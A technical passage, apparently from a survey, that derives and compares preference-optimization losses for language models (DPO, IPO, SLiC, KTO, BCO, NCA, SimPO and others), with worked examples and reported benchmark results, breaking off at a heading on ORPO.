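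All six losses are also limited to preferences that a difference of two scores can express. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, both log-odds are 1, so a Bradley-Terry model must give A over C log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88%. If only 80% of people actually prefer A to C, their ranking is still consistent, but no Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce their preferences. Wills and colleagues proved that a larger network can't remove this error.

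### The equivalence theorem

Tang and colleagues extended DPO's equivalence with RLHF to any f. If a developer fits an explicit reward model by minimizing f of the reward difference, and then finds the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty, that policy also minimizes the GPO loss with the same f.

By the inversion formula from the previous section, a reward and the implicit reward of its optimal policy differ only by a term that cancels within each pair. They therefore have the same loss, so minimizing over rewards is equivalent to minimizing over implicit rewards. The choice of f affects how the reward is fit, and the KL-regularized step is the same for every f.

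The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum. With the logistic loss, this fails if one response always wins.

### When one response always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) motivates IPO with this failure. Suppose every labeler prefers A to B. The Bradley-Terry model gives a preference probability of 1 only if the reward difference is infinite. An infinite difference divided by β is still infinite, so the KL penalty has no effect and the optimal policy never produces B, whatever the value of β.

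Small samples produce the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three labelers will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With only one label per pair, every recorded preference looks unanimous. An explicit reward model trained on such labels would also need infinite rewards to minimize its loss. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice it underfits, partly because developers regularize it, and that this keeps the final policy closer to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

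Azar et al. blamed DPO's overfitting on the quantity that RLHF and DPO maximize. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward of a response is, up to a constant, its average log-odds of beating another response. Raising a win probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3. IPO keeps the usual KL penalty but uses the win probability as the reward, meaning the probability that people prefer a response to a random one from the policy that generated the dataset. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the log-ratios of two responses under the optimal policy can differ by at most 1/β.

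To avoid estimating win probabilities, Azar and colleagues derived a loss that needs only the labels. It uses each pair twice, once in each order, with a target of 1/β for the log-ratio difference when the chosen response comes first and 0 when it comes second. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\rho - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + \rho^2\Big] = \Big(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

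With two responses, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference for A, IPO's optimal policy gives A a probability of σ(1/(2β)). This probability is 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. DPO's optimal policy gives A a probability of 1 in all three cases.

Azar and colleagues also used both methods to train policies on a toy problem with three responses and three labels, in which A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. Over 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy's probability for A converged to 1 at every β they tried, while the IPO policy stayed closer to the uniform reference model as β increased. Their experiments didn't include a language model.

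### How the tail of the loss limits the margin

The difference comes from the shape of f at large margins. The logistic loss never stops falling, so increasing the margin on a pair with a unanimous label always lowers the loss. The squared loss has its minimum at a margin of 1 and rises beyond it, so training reduces a margin that overshoots. The hinge loss is flat beyond 1, so it pushes the margin neither up nor down there.

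Tang and colleagues repeated the three-response problem with all six losses at β = 1. The policy converged to always choosing A with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, but stayed closer to the reference model with the hinge, squared and truncated quadratic losses.

In real training, a run of ordinary length may end long before the logistic loss drives the probabilities to 0 or 1, because the slope of the loss is only about −0.00005 at a margin of 10. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can limit overfitting, and Tang and colleagues point out that real preferences are almost never deterministic.

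A rising tail also has a drawback, because it penalizes pairs for being too confidently right. The squared loss is 4 at a margin of 3, the same as at −1. The slope at negative margins determines how much influence badly ranked pairs have, and some of those pairs have wrong labels. At a margin of −4, the slope is about −55 for the exponential loss, −10 for the squared loss, −1 for the logistic and hinge losses, and −0.03 for the Savage loss. Such pairs therefore have almost no influence under the Savage loss, which is why statisticians consider it robust to outliers. FocalPO's modification of DPO also reduces their influence.

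IPO's target limits only the difference between the two log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the probability of each response can still move far from its reference value. In the worked pair, both responses have become less likely, but ρ equals IPO's target of 5 at β = 0.1, so the IPO loss is 0.

### β means something different for each loss

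In GPO's form, the squared loss for the worked pair is 0.25, and its minimum is at ρ = 10. The two versions disagree because GPO's β is twice the β in IPO's own formula:

$$\Big(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = \frac{(2\beta\rho - 1)^2}{4\beta^2}$$

The denominator also changes the size of the gradient. At β = 0.1, the losses compare as follows.

| Loss at β = 0.1 | Slope in ρ at the start | ρ at which the push on a pair ends |
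|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.05 | never |
| SLiC (hinge) | −0.1 | 10 |
| IPO, GPO's form | −0.2 | 10 |
| IPO, original form | −10 | 5 |

At the start of training, the gradient of the original IPO loss is 200 times as large as DPO's. Adaptive optimizers offset much of this difference, but a developer who replaces DPO with IPO and keeps the same β still changes the strength of the regularization as well as the loss.

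Tang and colleagues derived an approximate exchange rate. Near a margin of zero, any smooth f looks like a parabola, so the loss behaves like the squared loss with a rescaled constant:

$$\beta' = \left|\frac{f''(0)}{f'(0)}\right| \beta$$

For the logistic loss the ratio is one half, so DPO needs about twice the β of the squared loss as written in GPO to get the same initial regularization. This regularization acts only on responses in the dataset, so it differs from the KL penalty in RLHF. The factor of about two does not hold at larger margins, where the tails of the two losses differ.

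### SLiC and the reference model

The first version of SLiC for human preferences did not use the implicit reward at all. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied the hinge to the policy's own log-probabilities and added a supervised term to keep the policy close to the SFT model:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

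Here δ is the required gap, λ is a weight, and y_target is either a human-written response or the best of several samples. This loss needs no reference model in memory. Unlike a hinge on the implicit reward, it does not adjust for which response the model favoured before training. With δ = 1, the hinge term for the worked pair falls from 3 to 0, since the policy now gives the chosen response a log-probability 3 higher than the rejected one. The hinge on the implicit reward falls only from 1 to 0.5.

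On Reddit summarization, human raters preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to those of the 6-billion-parameter PPO model from Stiennon and colleagues in 66% of comparisons. The SLiC-HF summaries were slightly longer, and the two models scored about the same when length was controlled.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, added the reference model to the hinge loss, producing the version that Tang and colleagues call SLiC. They described DPO as logistic regression on preference pairs and the new loss as its support vector machine counterpart. Their experiments separate the effects of the loss, the reference model and the data. The figures below are win rates against the datasets' target responses, as judged by Google's PaLM 2-L. "Existing pairs" come from the original human-labelled datasets. For "new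 pairs", the researchers drew responses from an estimate of the optimal policy and labelled them with a reward model.

| Loss | Summaries, existing pairs | Summaries, new pairs | Dialogue, existing pairs | Dialogue, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with reference | 67.7% | 71.9% | 24.0% | 41.0% |
| Hinge, with reference | 66.6% | 70.8% | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Hinge, no reference | 60.5% | 69.3% | 15.7% | 32.6% |

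Replacing the logistic loss with the hinge loss lowered scores by 1 to 2.4 points. Removing the reference model from the hinge loss lowered them by 1.5 to 7.2 points. On dialogue, using the new pairs raised scores by more than 15 points with every loss. In a separate study with human raters, Liu and colleagues compared the logistic and hinge losses, both with the reference model and the new pairs, and found that neither was clearly better.

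### Do the losses perform differently?

To compare all six losses, Tang and colleagues relabelled a summarization dataset with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, whose labels they treated as correct. They then trained T5 models with fewer than a billion parameters each over a wide range of β, and evaluated them every 2,000 steps up to 20,000.

For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The curves of quality against KL divergence looked much the same, peaking at similar heights and distances. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and mostly around 10 for the others. At large β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closest to the reference model, the hinge came next, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses let it move furthest. By the exchange rate, the exponential and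 squared losses should have kept the policy equally close, so the tail of the loss evidently matters even under strong regularization.

A second experiment used the original human labels, with a PaLM 2 model as judge. All six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1 and reached similar win rates. The choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. Both experiments used small models and a single task, so they don't rule out larger differences between the losses with bigger models or on other tasks. They do suggest that when losses are compared at a single fixed β, a difference in regularization can look like a difference in quality.

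*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at a fixed β of 0.1 on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Averaged over three tasks, the win rates against reference texts were 77% for DPO, 80% for IPO and 83% for SLiC, with standard deviations of 3 to 7 points across seeds. When the researchers trained on fresh responses from the current policy, the win rates rose to 88–91%. When they also updated the reference model to match the policy that wrote the responses, all three methods reached about 93% or 94%. As in the work of Liu and colleagues, changes to the data made more difference than changes to f. The same reward model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, which may have inflated the gains.

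### Losses that use rating gaps

A preference label doesn't show how much better the chosen response is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 99.3% of labelers will choose a response whose reward is 5 higher than the other's, and 99.995% will choose it if its reward is 10 higher. Telling these cases apart takes many labels. When the labels are unanimous, minimizing the logistic loss keeps increasing the reward gap without limit, while IPO sets the same target gap for every pair.

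Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, assumed that each pair also comes with a rating gap Δ, an estimate of how much better the chosen response is. They added the rating to the reward in the RLHF objective, with a constant β₁ that is smaller the more one trusts the ratings. Repeating the DPO derivation gives a shifted margin, which they used in a logistic loss (RDPO) and a squared one (RIPO):

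$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\rho - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RIPO}} = \Big(\beta\rho - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta - \frac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

If the worked pair had a rating gap of 2 and β₁ were 0.1, the margin inside the logistic function would fall from 0.5 to −1.5. The weight on the pair would rise from 0.38 to 0.82, so training would push the two responses further apart. In RIPO, the target for ρ would rise from 5 to 25.

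Their third loss, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the reward difference, with variance V. It adds a squared error to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\rho) + \frac{(\Delta - \beta\rho)^2}{2V}$$

The added term keeps the margin finite even when the labels are unanimous. Developers can also use pairs without ratings by leaving the term out for those pairs. Viano and colleagues proved a performance guarantee for ML-RDPO that worsens polynomially as the range of rewards grows, while the guarantees for known methods that learn from preference labels alone worsen exponentially.

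They tested the losses on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a dataset with ratings from GPT-4. Across the six combinations of model and benchmark, RDPO ranked first in three and second or third in the rest. RIPO did less well on average. IPO, one of the baselines, needed a β of 0.8, a learning rate a tenth of DPO's and an adjustment for response length to give good results. When they swapped the ratings within up to 30% of pairs, RDPO's performance fell quickly at β₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed at β₁ = 1/10. In another test, ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

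*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) adapts IPO's squared loss to two kinds of preference labels, one about reward and the other about cost. It first trains a policy on the reward preferences with the IPO loss. It then trains further policies with a rearranged version of that loss, which adds the cost preferences and a multiplier that sets their weight.

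The rating-based losses still depend only on differences. A pair of excellent responses and a pair of poor ones have the same loss if they have the same rating gap and the same ρ, although a developer might want the model to imitate both excellent responses and avoid both poor ones.

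## KTO, BCO and NCA: scoring each response on its own

Users of a chat product often give a single response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without comparing it to another. These ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than preference pairs. A developer can still compute the implicit reward, because the formula $r_\theta(x,y) = \beta h_\theta(x,y)$ involves only one response. But a loss on one response (a pointwise loss) needs a reward value that divides good responses from bad ones, whereas a pairwise loss needs only the difference between two rewards.

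### Where zero lies

The simplest pointwise loss is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a binary classifier. It treats $\sigma(r_\theta)$ as the probability that a response is good. The loss is $-\log \sigma(r_\theta)$ for a response marked good and $-\log \sigma(-r_\theta)$ for one marked bad. The boundary between good and bad is therefore a reward of zero, where the policy and the reference model give the response the same probability.

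In the worked pair, the chosen response has an implicit reward of −0.1 and the rejected one −0.6. If the chosen response is labeled good and the rejected one bad, cross-entropy pushes the chosen response up with weight σ(0.1) = 0.52 and the rejected one down with weight σ(−0.6) = 0.35. DPO applies a single weight of 0.38 to both. Cross-entropy penalizes the chosen response's reward for being below zero, even though the implicit reward already ranks the pair correctly. If the two rewards were 0.3 and −0.2, DPO's weight would still be 0.38, but the cross-entropy weights would be 0.43 and 0.45.

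The problem is the partition term, β log Z(x), which cancels only when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example with two possible responses, A and B had true rewards of 2.0 and 0.8. If people approve of a response with probability σ(r), 88% would approve of A and 69% of B. At β = 1, however, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy are 0.43 and −0.77, so the classifier gives B only a 32% chance of being good. To correct this, the classifier would have to add β log Z(x) to the implicit reward, but that term differs from prompt to prompt and nobody can compute it. KTO, BCO and NCA each replace it with a rule for setting the zero point of the reward.

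### KTO: the policy's average response

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) takes its form from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced the theory's power function, which is numerically unstable in training, with the logistic function:

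$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight good and bad responses, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies to the response $y$. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model.

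Because that divergence is an average log-ratio, subtracting it would remove the partition term exactly: β log Z(x) is the same for every response and therefore equals its own average. For any reward r under which the current policy is optimal,

$$\beta\big(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0\big) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

With an exact $z_0$, a "good" response is one that beats the policy's current average for that prompt.

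Computing $z_0$ exactly would require slow sampling, so KTO uses a rough estimate. It matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. All prompts in the batch share the result, so the method assumes that one reference point suits them all. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, with a fixed reference point, adding a prompt-dependent amount to the rewards changes KTO's values but does not affect DPO. KTO does not backpropagate through $z_0$, so the reference point affects the size of each example's gradient but not its direction.

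KTO weights each response's gradient by σ(u)σ(−u), where u is the reward minus the reference point. This weight peaks at u = 0 and falls toward zero on both sides. At u = −4, a response marked good has a weight of 0.02 under KTO and 0.98 under cross-entropy. Like the Savage loss, KTO gives little weight to examples that look mislabelled. It can also give too little weight to correct examples that are hard to learn, for which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data.

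"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tested KTO on preference datasets by splitting each pair into one good and one bad response. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model, KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and DPO scored 40.0%. KTO still reached 49.5% without the reference point, so most of the gain came from elsewhere in the loss. With only one response per prompt, which leaves no pairs, it scored 50.0%. The advantage was less certain on a dataset of human-written conversations. There, KTO with one response per prompt won 63% of comparisons with the dataset's target responses and DPO won 60%, each with a 90% confidence interval of about ±4 points.

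Real feedback often contains unequal numbers of good and bad responses, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for the imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight on good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones. When they discarded 90% of the good responses and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, KTO still gave better results than DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

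One of the KTO paper's theoretical arguments is weaker because it compares the direction of a single KTO step with DPO's final optimum. When labelers disagree about a pair, a KTO update raises the relative probability of the majority's choice, whereas DPO's optimal policy can still give the minority's choice a higher probability if a poor reference model does. But DPO's first step also raises the relative probability of the majority's choice.

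### BCO: the midpoint between good and bad

Binary classifier optimization (BCO) returns to cross-entropy and moves its zero. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, began by proving that cross-entropy is always larger than the DPO loss. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two implicit rewards,

$$(1 + e^{-r_w})(1 + e^{r_l}) = 1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)} + e^{-r_w} + e^{r_l}$$

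The logarithm of the left side is the pair's cross-entropy, and the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right is its DPO loss. The other two terms are positive, so the DPO loss is always less than the cross-entropy, and driving the cross-entropy toward zero also drives the DPO loss toward zero. For the worked pair, the cross-entropy is 1.18 and the DPO loss is 0.47.

Subtracting a constant δ from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged but changes the two extra terms. Their sum is smallest when δ is the midpoint of the two rewards. In the worked pair the midpoint is −0.35, so the shifted rewards are 0.25 and −0.25 and both weights are 0.44. The cross-entropy falls only to 1.15, so the bound remains loose at such a small margin.

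BCO has no paired response to compare with, so it sets δ halfway between the average reward of all good responses and the average reward of all bad ones, and updates it as a running average. A small example shows why this can work. Suppose one prompt has two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. Response A makes up 80% of the responses marked good and 20% of those marked bad. The ideal classifier scores are then log 4 = 1.39 for A and −1.39 for B, but no policy has those implicit rewards. Minimizing cross-entropy without the shift gives A a probability of 0.89. Subtracting δ from the rewards during training raises that probability to 0.94. The implicit rewards are then 0.63 and −2.14, δ is −0.75, and the shifted rewards equal the ideal scores. In this example, −δ equals log Z(x). In a real dataset, the partition function differs between prompts,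 but BCO uses the same δ for all of them.

BCO also corrects for a difference in prompts. If a deployed model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up marks will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down marks from coding prompts. BCO therefore gives each bad response a weight w(x), the estimated odds that its prompt belongs to the thumbs-up data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log \sigma(r_\theta - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[w(x) \log \sigma(-(r_\theta - \delta))\big]$$

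A small classifier trained on the prompts estimates the odds. The drawback of the weighting is that it reduces the influence of bad responses to the prompts on which the model does worst.

Jung and colleagues tested both corrections on a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model, using GPT-4 to compare its responses with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The win rate was 12.2% with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the prompt weights and 16.2% with both. On paired data, where the preferred and rejected responses share the same prompts, the shift made cross-entropy perform about as well as DPO.

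In Jung and colleagues' experiments, KTO gained only about half as much as DPO on one of the paired datasets, contrary to the results of Ethayarajh and colleagues. Jung and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method, while Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate, so this shared learning rate may explain part of the gap.

### NCA: the reference model's own probability

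Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) keeps zero where plain cross-entropy has it and changes the labels instead. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine that a coin flip decides whether a response comes from the optimal policy π* or from the reference model. The probability that it came from π* is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

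A log-ratio of zero means the two sources are equally likely. The partition function is already part of π*, so the classifier needs no offset.

Samples from π* are not available, so NCA reweights the ones it has. For K responses to one prompt with ratings $s_i$ and a temperature α,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[w_i \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i)\big) + \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma\big(-r_\theta(x,y_i)\big)\right], \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}}$$

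The first term raises a response's probability and the second lowers it. At the start of training, the probability rises if $w_i$ exceeds 1/K. NCA uses the K responses to estimate Z(x), so it cannot learn from a single thumbs-up. The derivation assumes that the responses come from the reference model, but in UltraFeedback, the dataset for the main experiments, they come from various other models.

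For a preference pair, the chosen response gets all the weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-r_l)$$

The sum of the terms in $r_w$ is smallest at $r_w$ = log 2, or about 0.69. At β = 1, this means doubling the chosen response's probability, as if its share of the two responses' total rose from half to all. The theory strictly applies only at β = 1, because it equates the reward with the log-ratio itself. At β = 0.1, reaching the same reward means multiplying the probability by 1,024.

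The table compares the pushes on the worked pair, before multiplication by β.

| Loss | Where zero lies | Upward push on chosen | Downward push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | not needed | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Cross-entropy | reference model's probability | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| KTO | policy's average log-ratio (taken as 0 here) | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| BCO | midpoint of good and bad rewards (−0.35 here) | 0.44 | 0.44 |
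| NCA | reference model's probability | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Chen and colleagues compared NCA with DPO on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems. The probability of the chosen responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 24.5% on eight benchmarks before preference training, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA. Nearly three quarters of NCA's lead over DPO came from two sets of arithmetic word problems. The larger Mixtral 8×7B model's average fell from 56.3% to 50.1% after DPO and rose to 57.9% after NCA. The two methods performed similarly on general instructions. Chen and colleagues suggest that NCA suits tasks where the chosen response is a correct answer worth copying, not just the better of two.

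### Cal-DPO and APO-Zero: pointwise losses on pairs

Developers can also use pointwise terms on ordinary pairs to control each response's probability separately. Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO), from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, adds two squared errors to a DPO term without β:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\rho) + \Big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(h_\theta(x,y_l) + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

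This loss assumes that every chosen response has a true reward of ½ and every rejected one −½, with no partition term. At β = 0.1, the target log-ratios are therefore 5 and −5. The worked pair has log-ratios of −1 and −6, so the squared errors are 36 and 1. Almost all of the loss comes from the chosen response, which training would make more likely, whereas the IPO loss for the same pair is 0.

APO-Zero, a form of anchored preference optimization, minimizes $-\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$. Up to a constant, this is KTO with its reference point at zero and equal weights. APO-Zero always pushes up the probability of the chosen response. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider this wrong for some data. If a model's own responses usually deserve 9 out of 10 and the chosen responses deserve 8, imitating the chosen responses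 makes the model worse. About 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they trained. For such cases they propose APO-Down, which lowers the probability of both responses while widening the gap between them.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) classifies NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero as pointwise and reports that no method tuned in the study clearly beat DPO.

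### Losses as estimates of a divergence

A line of work that began with Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, explains pointwise losses without a reward model or the Bradley-Terry assumption. It starts from two distributions, $\mathcal{D}^+$ for good responses and $\mathcal{D}^-$ for bad ones, and treats training as a way to measure how far apart they are. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, give the general loss:

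$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(r_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[f^*(g(r_\theta))\big]$$

The convex function f defines the divergence, f* is its convex conjugate, and g is an increasing function whose outputs lie in the domain of f*. If $r_\theta$ can take any values, the minimum loss is minus the divergence between $\mathcal{D}^+$ and $\mathcal{D}^-$.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) lists KTO, BCO and KLDO, a method from the 2025 paper, as special cases. The table omits constants and how far each method shifts zero. R is how many times more common a response is among good responses than among bad ones.

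| Method | Divergence | Loss on a good response | Loss on a bad response | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | total variation | −σ(r) | σ(r) | +∞ if R > 1, −∞ if R < 1 |
| BCO | Jensen-Shannon | −log σ(r) | −log σ(−r) | log R |
| KLDO | KL | −r | exp(r − 1) | 1 + log R |

If a response is four times as common among the good responses as among the bad ones, its optimal reward is 1.39 under BCO's divergence and unbounded under KTO's. In practice, KTO's gradient shrinks as the reward grows, which keeps the reward from growing far.

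Under this account, training multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that never falls as R rises. The exact formula does not account for the problem of zero, which arises because implicit rewards cannot take arbitrary values. In the two-response example above, the formula gives A a probability of 0.94, while the policy that minimizes plain cross-entropy gives A 0.89, a difference that BCO's shift removes.

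Safety training should also move a model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts apart. If the good response is a refusal for harmful prompts and compliance for safe ones, the policy must in effect classify prompts. Haldar and colleagues found this separation after every method they tried, and models with more separation resisted attacks better.

The February 2026 experiments repeated the test with more divergences. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose separation before training was 2.5. GCG attacks add optimized strings of text to harmful requests, and SALAD is a separate set of attack prompts.

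| Loss | Separation | GCG attacks that succeed | SALAD attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.8 | 37% | 79% |
| KTO | 6.0 | 21% | 68% |
| Total variation | 13.5 | 12% | 39% |
| BCO | 8.5 | 14% | 45% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 9.1 | 17% | 54% |
| KL | 8.3 | 22% | 57% |
| Reverse KL | 14.3 | 1% | 9% |
| Pearson χ² | 17.3 | 0% | 16% |

Greater separation mostly went with fewer successful attacks, and the average score on three tests of general ability stayed between 47% and 49% for every loss. But the divergence alone does not determine how many attacks succeed, since KTO and the total-variation loss estimate the same divergence and nearly twice as many attacks succeeded with KTO. One difference between the two is KTO's reference point, so where a loss places zero may matter as much as which divergence it estimates.

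No single divergence did best in every experiment. Among these losses, Pearson χ² had the best combined score for safety and general ability at 7 billion parameters, while reverse KL did at 1.5 billion. When Haldar, Xing and Song extended the approach to rankings of five responses, total variation and reverse KL did best across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

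## SimPO and ORPO: changing the score or dropping the reference model

The losses in the previous two sections all start from β times the log-ratio. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) replace it with scores that depend on the policy alone, so they need no reference model. Another method, f-DPO, keeps the reference model but applies a different function to the ratio of the policy and reference probabilities. Its score follows from a modified RLHF objective, as DPO's follows from the original one. SimPO's score follows only partly from an objective, and ORPO's does not follow from one.

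### SimPO: average log-probability with a target margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by the average log-probability of its tokens. They also subtract a target margin γ, by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

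Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The SimPO paper recommends a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Because SimPO divides by |y|, a β of 2 multiplies the log-probability of a 20-token response by 0.1, which is DPO's usual β.

Meng and colleagues dropped the reference model for two reasons. First, running it takes time and memory. Second, DPO's reward measures a change from the reference model, but the finished policy generates text from its own probabilities alone. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that the DPO reward ranked correctly, the policy gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

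The example pair is such a case if the chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected response has 30. The table gives five possible scores before they are multiplied by β.

| Score | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio (DPO) | −1 | −6 | 5 |
| Log-ratio per token | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| Log-probability | −43 | −46 | 3 |
| Log-probability per token (SimPO) | −2.15 | −1.53 | −0.62 |
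| Log-odds of the per-token probability (ORPO) | −2.03 | −1.29 | −0.74 |

Dividing by length or dropping the reference model alone does not reverse the ranking of this pair, but doing both does. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the SimPO loss is 2.34, and the weight on the pair is 0.90, compared with a weight of 0.38 for DPO.

The mismatch with generation does not show that DPO ranks such pairs incorrectly, because ordinary sampling draws one token at a time and does not use the average log-likelihood. Developers use that average mainly to rank finished candidates.

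Dropping the reference model saves a modest amount of time and memory. Meng and colleagues found that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs took about 20% less time and 10% less memory with SimPO than with a standard DPO implementation. They note that DPO would need no more memory than SimPO if the implementation ran the reference model separately from training.

The target margin γ resembles IPO's target, but the logistic loss still favours a wider gap between the two responses after they reach the margin. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the modelled preference probability is 0.5 when the chosen response's average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's. Raising γ improved the score's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, but win rates rose and then fell, and the chosen responses became less likely.

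### Length bias

Summed log-probabilities favour short responses. If two responses both average −1.5 per token, one with 20 tokens totals −30 and one with 30 tokens totals −45. Training would have to raise the longer one's average above −1.0 to rank it first, and this could make the model overconfident in long text. When the chosen response is the shorter one, the sum favours it because of its length. In the worked pair, the chosen response's sum is 3 higher than the rejected response's, although its tokens are less likely on average.

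In DPO, the reference model's log-probability is summed over the same tokens, so subtracting it removes much of this effect of length. SimPO has no reference model, so it divides the log-probability by the response's length instead.

Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SimPO but without the division by length. It produced long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 11.9%, compared with 21.5% for full SimPO and 15.1% for DPO. Keeping the division but setting γ to zero lowered SimPO's win rate less, to 16.8%. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. This correlation does not directly predict how much a model writes, since DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's.

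### ORPO: log-odds and a built-in SFT term

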